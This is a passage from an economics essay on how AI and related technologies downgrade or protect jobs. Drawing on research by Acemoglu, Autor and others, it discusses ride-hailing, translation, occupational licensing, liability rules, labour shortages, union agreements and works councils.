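Taxi driving, which satellite navigation opened to newcomers, is a better-documented case of downgrading. With ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft, newcomers in many places no longer needed a taxi licence either. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate from US survey data that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018. Their average earnings fell from 67% of the national average to 55%. (The main text of the paper puts the rise in employment at around 60%, but these counts imply 170%.)

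Some of the fall in earnings may come from shorter hours, since the figures are annual and many people drive part-time. But Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Berger, Chen and Frey which found that ride-hailing reduced drivers' wages. Passengers gained, and the new drivers, who greatly outnumber the old ones, presumably took the work because it was better than their alternatives.

IKEA had a use for more skilled workers because people who wanted a room designed would pay for a service that the bot did not provide. Ride-hailing passengers wanted the same journey for less money, and a driver's knowledge of the streets was worth little to them once an app could supply it. The ride-hailing companies also did not have to redesign the jobs of existing staff. They let new people drive, and competition from them downgraded the job.

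Translation is closer to an AI operator role, because many translators now correct machine drafts, but the figures on pay and employment conflict. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of professional translators in the United States has declined slightly and will probably fall further. They expect the most expert translators to remain in demand for diplomacy and books, in fewer but better-paid jobs. The government figures Edlich and Slok used show small changes in the opposite direction. Neither source measures the effect of moving a translator to correcting machine drafts.

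### What gives workers influence

Occupational licensing has the best-measured effects. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, a large body of research generally finds that it limits competition and raises prices, with mixed effects on quality at best. A licence can therefore keep an occupation's pay up after AI has made the work easier, but it does so by charging customers more and shutting other people out of the work. Acemoglu and colleagues propose loosening such rules so that nurse practitioners and paralegals can use AI to do more. This is only a proposal, but the growth of nurse practitioners shows how much work a rule change can open up.

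Legal responsibility can keep a person in a job without keeping the job skilled. In American aviation, mechanics without a federal certificate must work under someone who has one. An airline that bought the Automator would still need some certified mechanics, but perhaps only enough to supervise the others. Singh and colleagues report that about three-quarters of new code at Google now comes from AI and that engineers approve it. An employer that has to pay heavily for mistakes has a reason to hire people who can catch them, but if the law requires only a signature, the employer can choose the cheapest person allowed to sign. This is an inference from the economics of checking, not a measured effect of liability law on jobs.

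A labor shortage should also strengthen workers' position. Autor expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs, because birth rates have fallen and everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 has already been born. But employers can respond to a shortage without improving any jobs. Autor quotes a report that Japanese retailers coped by shortening their opening hours, installing avatars and hiring foreign students. A general shortage also doesn't make a particular skill scarce. An assessor who is one of few people looking for work can ask for more money, but an employer can still easily replace her with anyone else who is looking.

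Unions have already won some terms on AI, such as American actors' 2023 limits on using film recordings to train replicas. Hollywood screenwriters, who had welcomed word processors, also resisted AI during their strike that year. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that a word processor saves a writer time, while AI threatens to make the ability to write a story less valuable. The union agreements are in force, but their wording doesn't show what happened to members' pay or tasks afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues also want workers to have a say in how companies develop AI and more control over the use of their expertise as training data, but they don't estimate what either would achieve.

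Employers in countries such as Germany must consult elected bodies called works councils on some decisions, but the evidence on the councils' effects is indirect. The OECD's laboratory experiment on consultation did not test its designs in a workplace. The comparison of algorithmic management in eastern and western Europe covers whole regions, so it can't separate the effect of works councils from those of unions, labour law or the mix of industries.

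Workers' bargaining power can also make automation more attractive to employers. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that managers in conflict with a union may choose technology that lets them depend less on its members. In their account, an employer gains most from making workers replaceable when those workers have won the most through bargaining.
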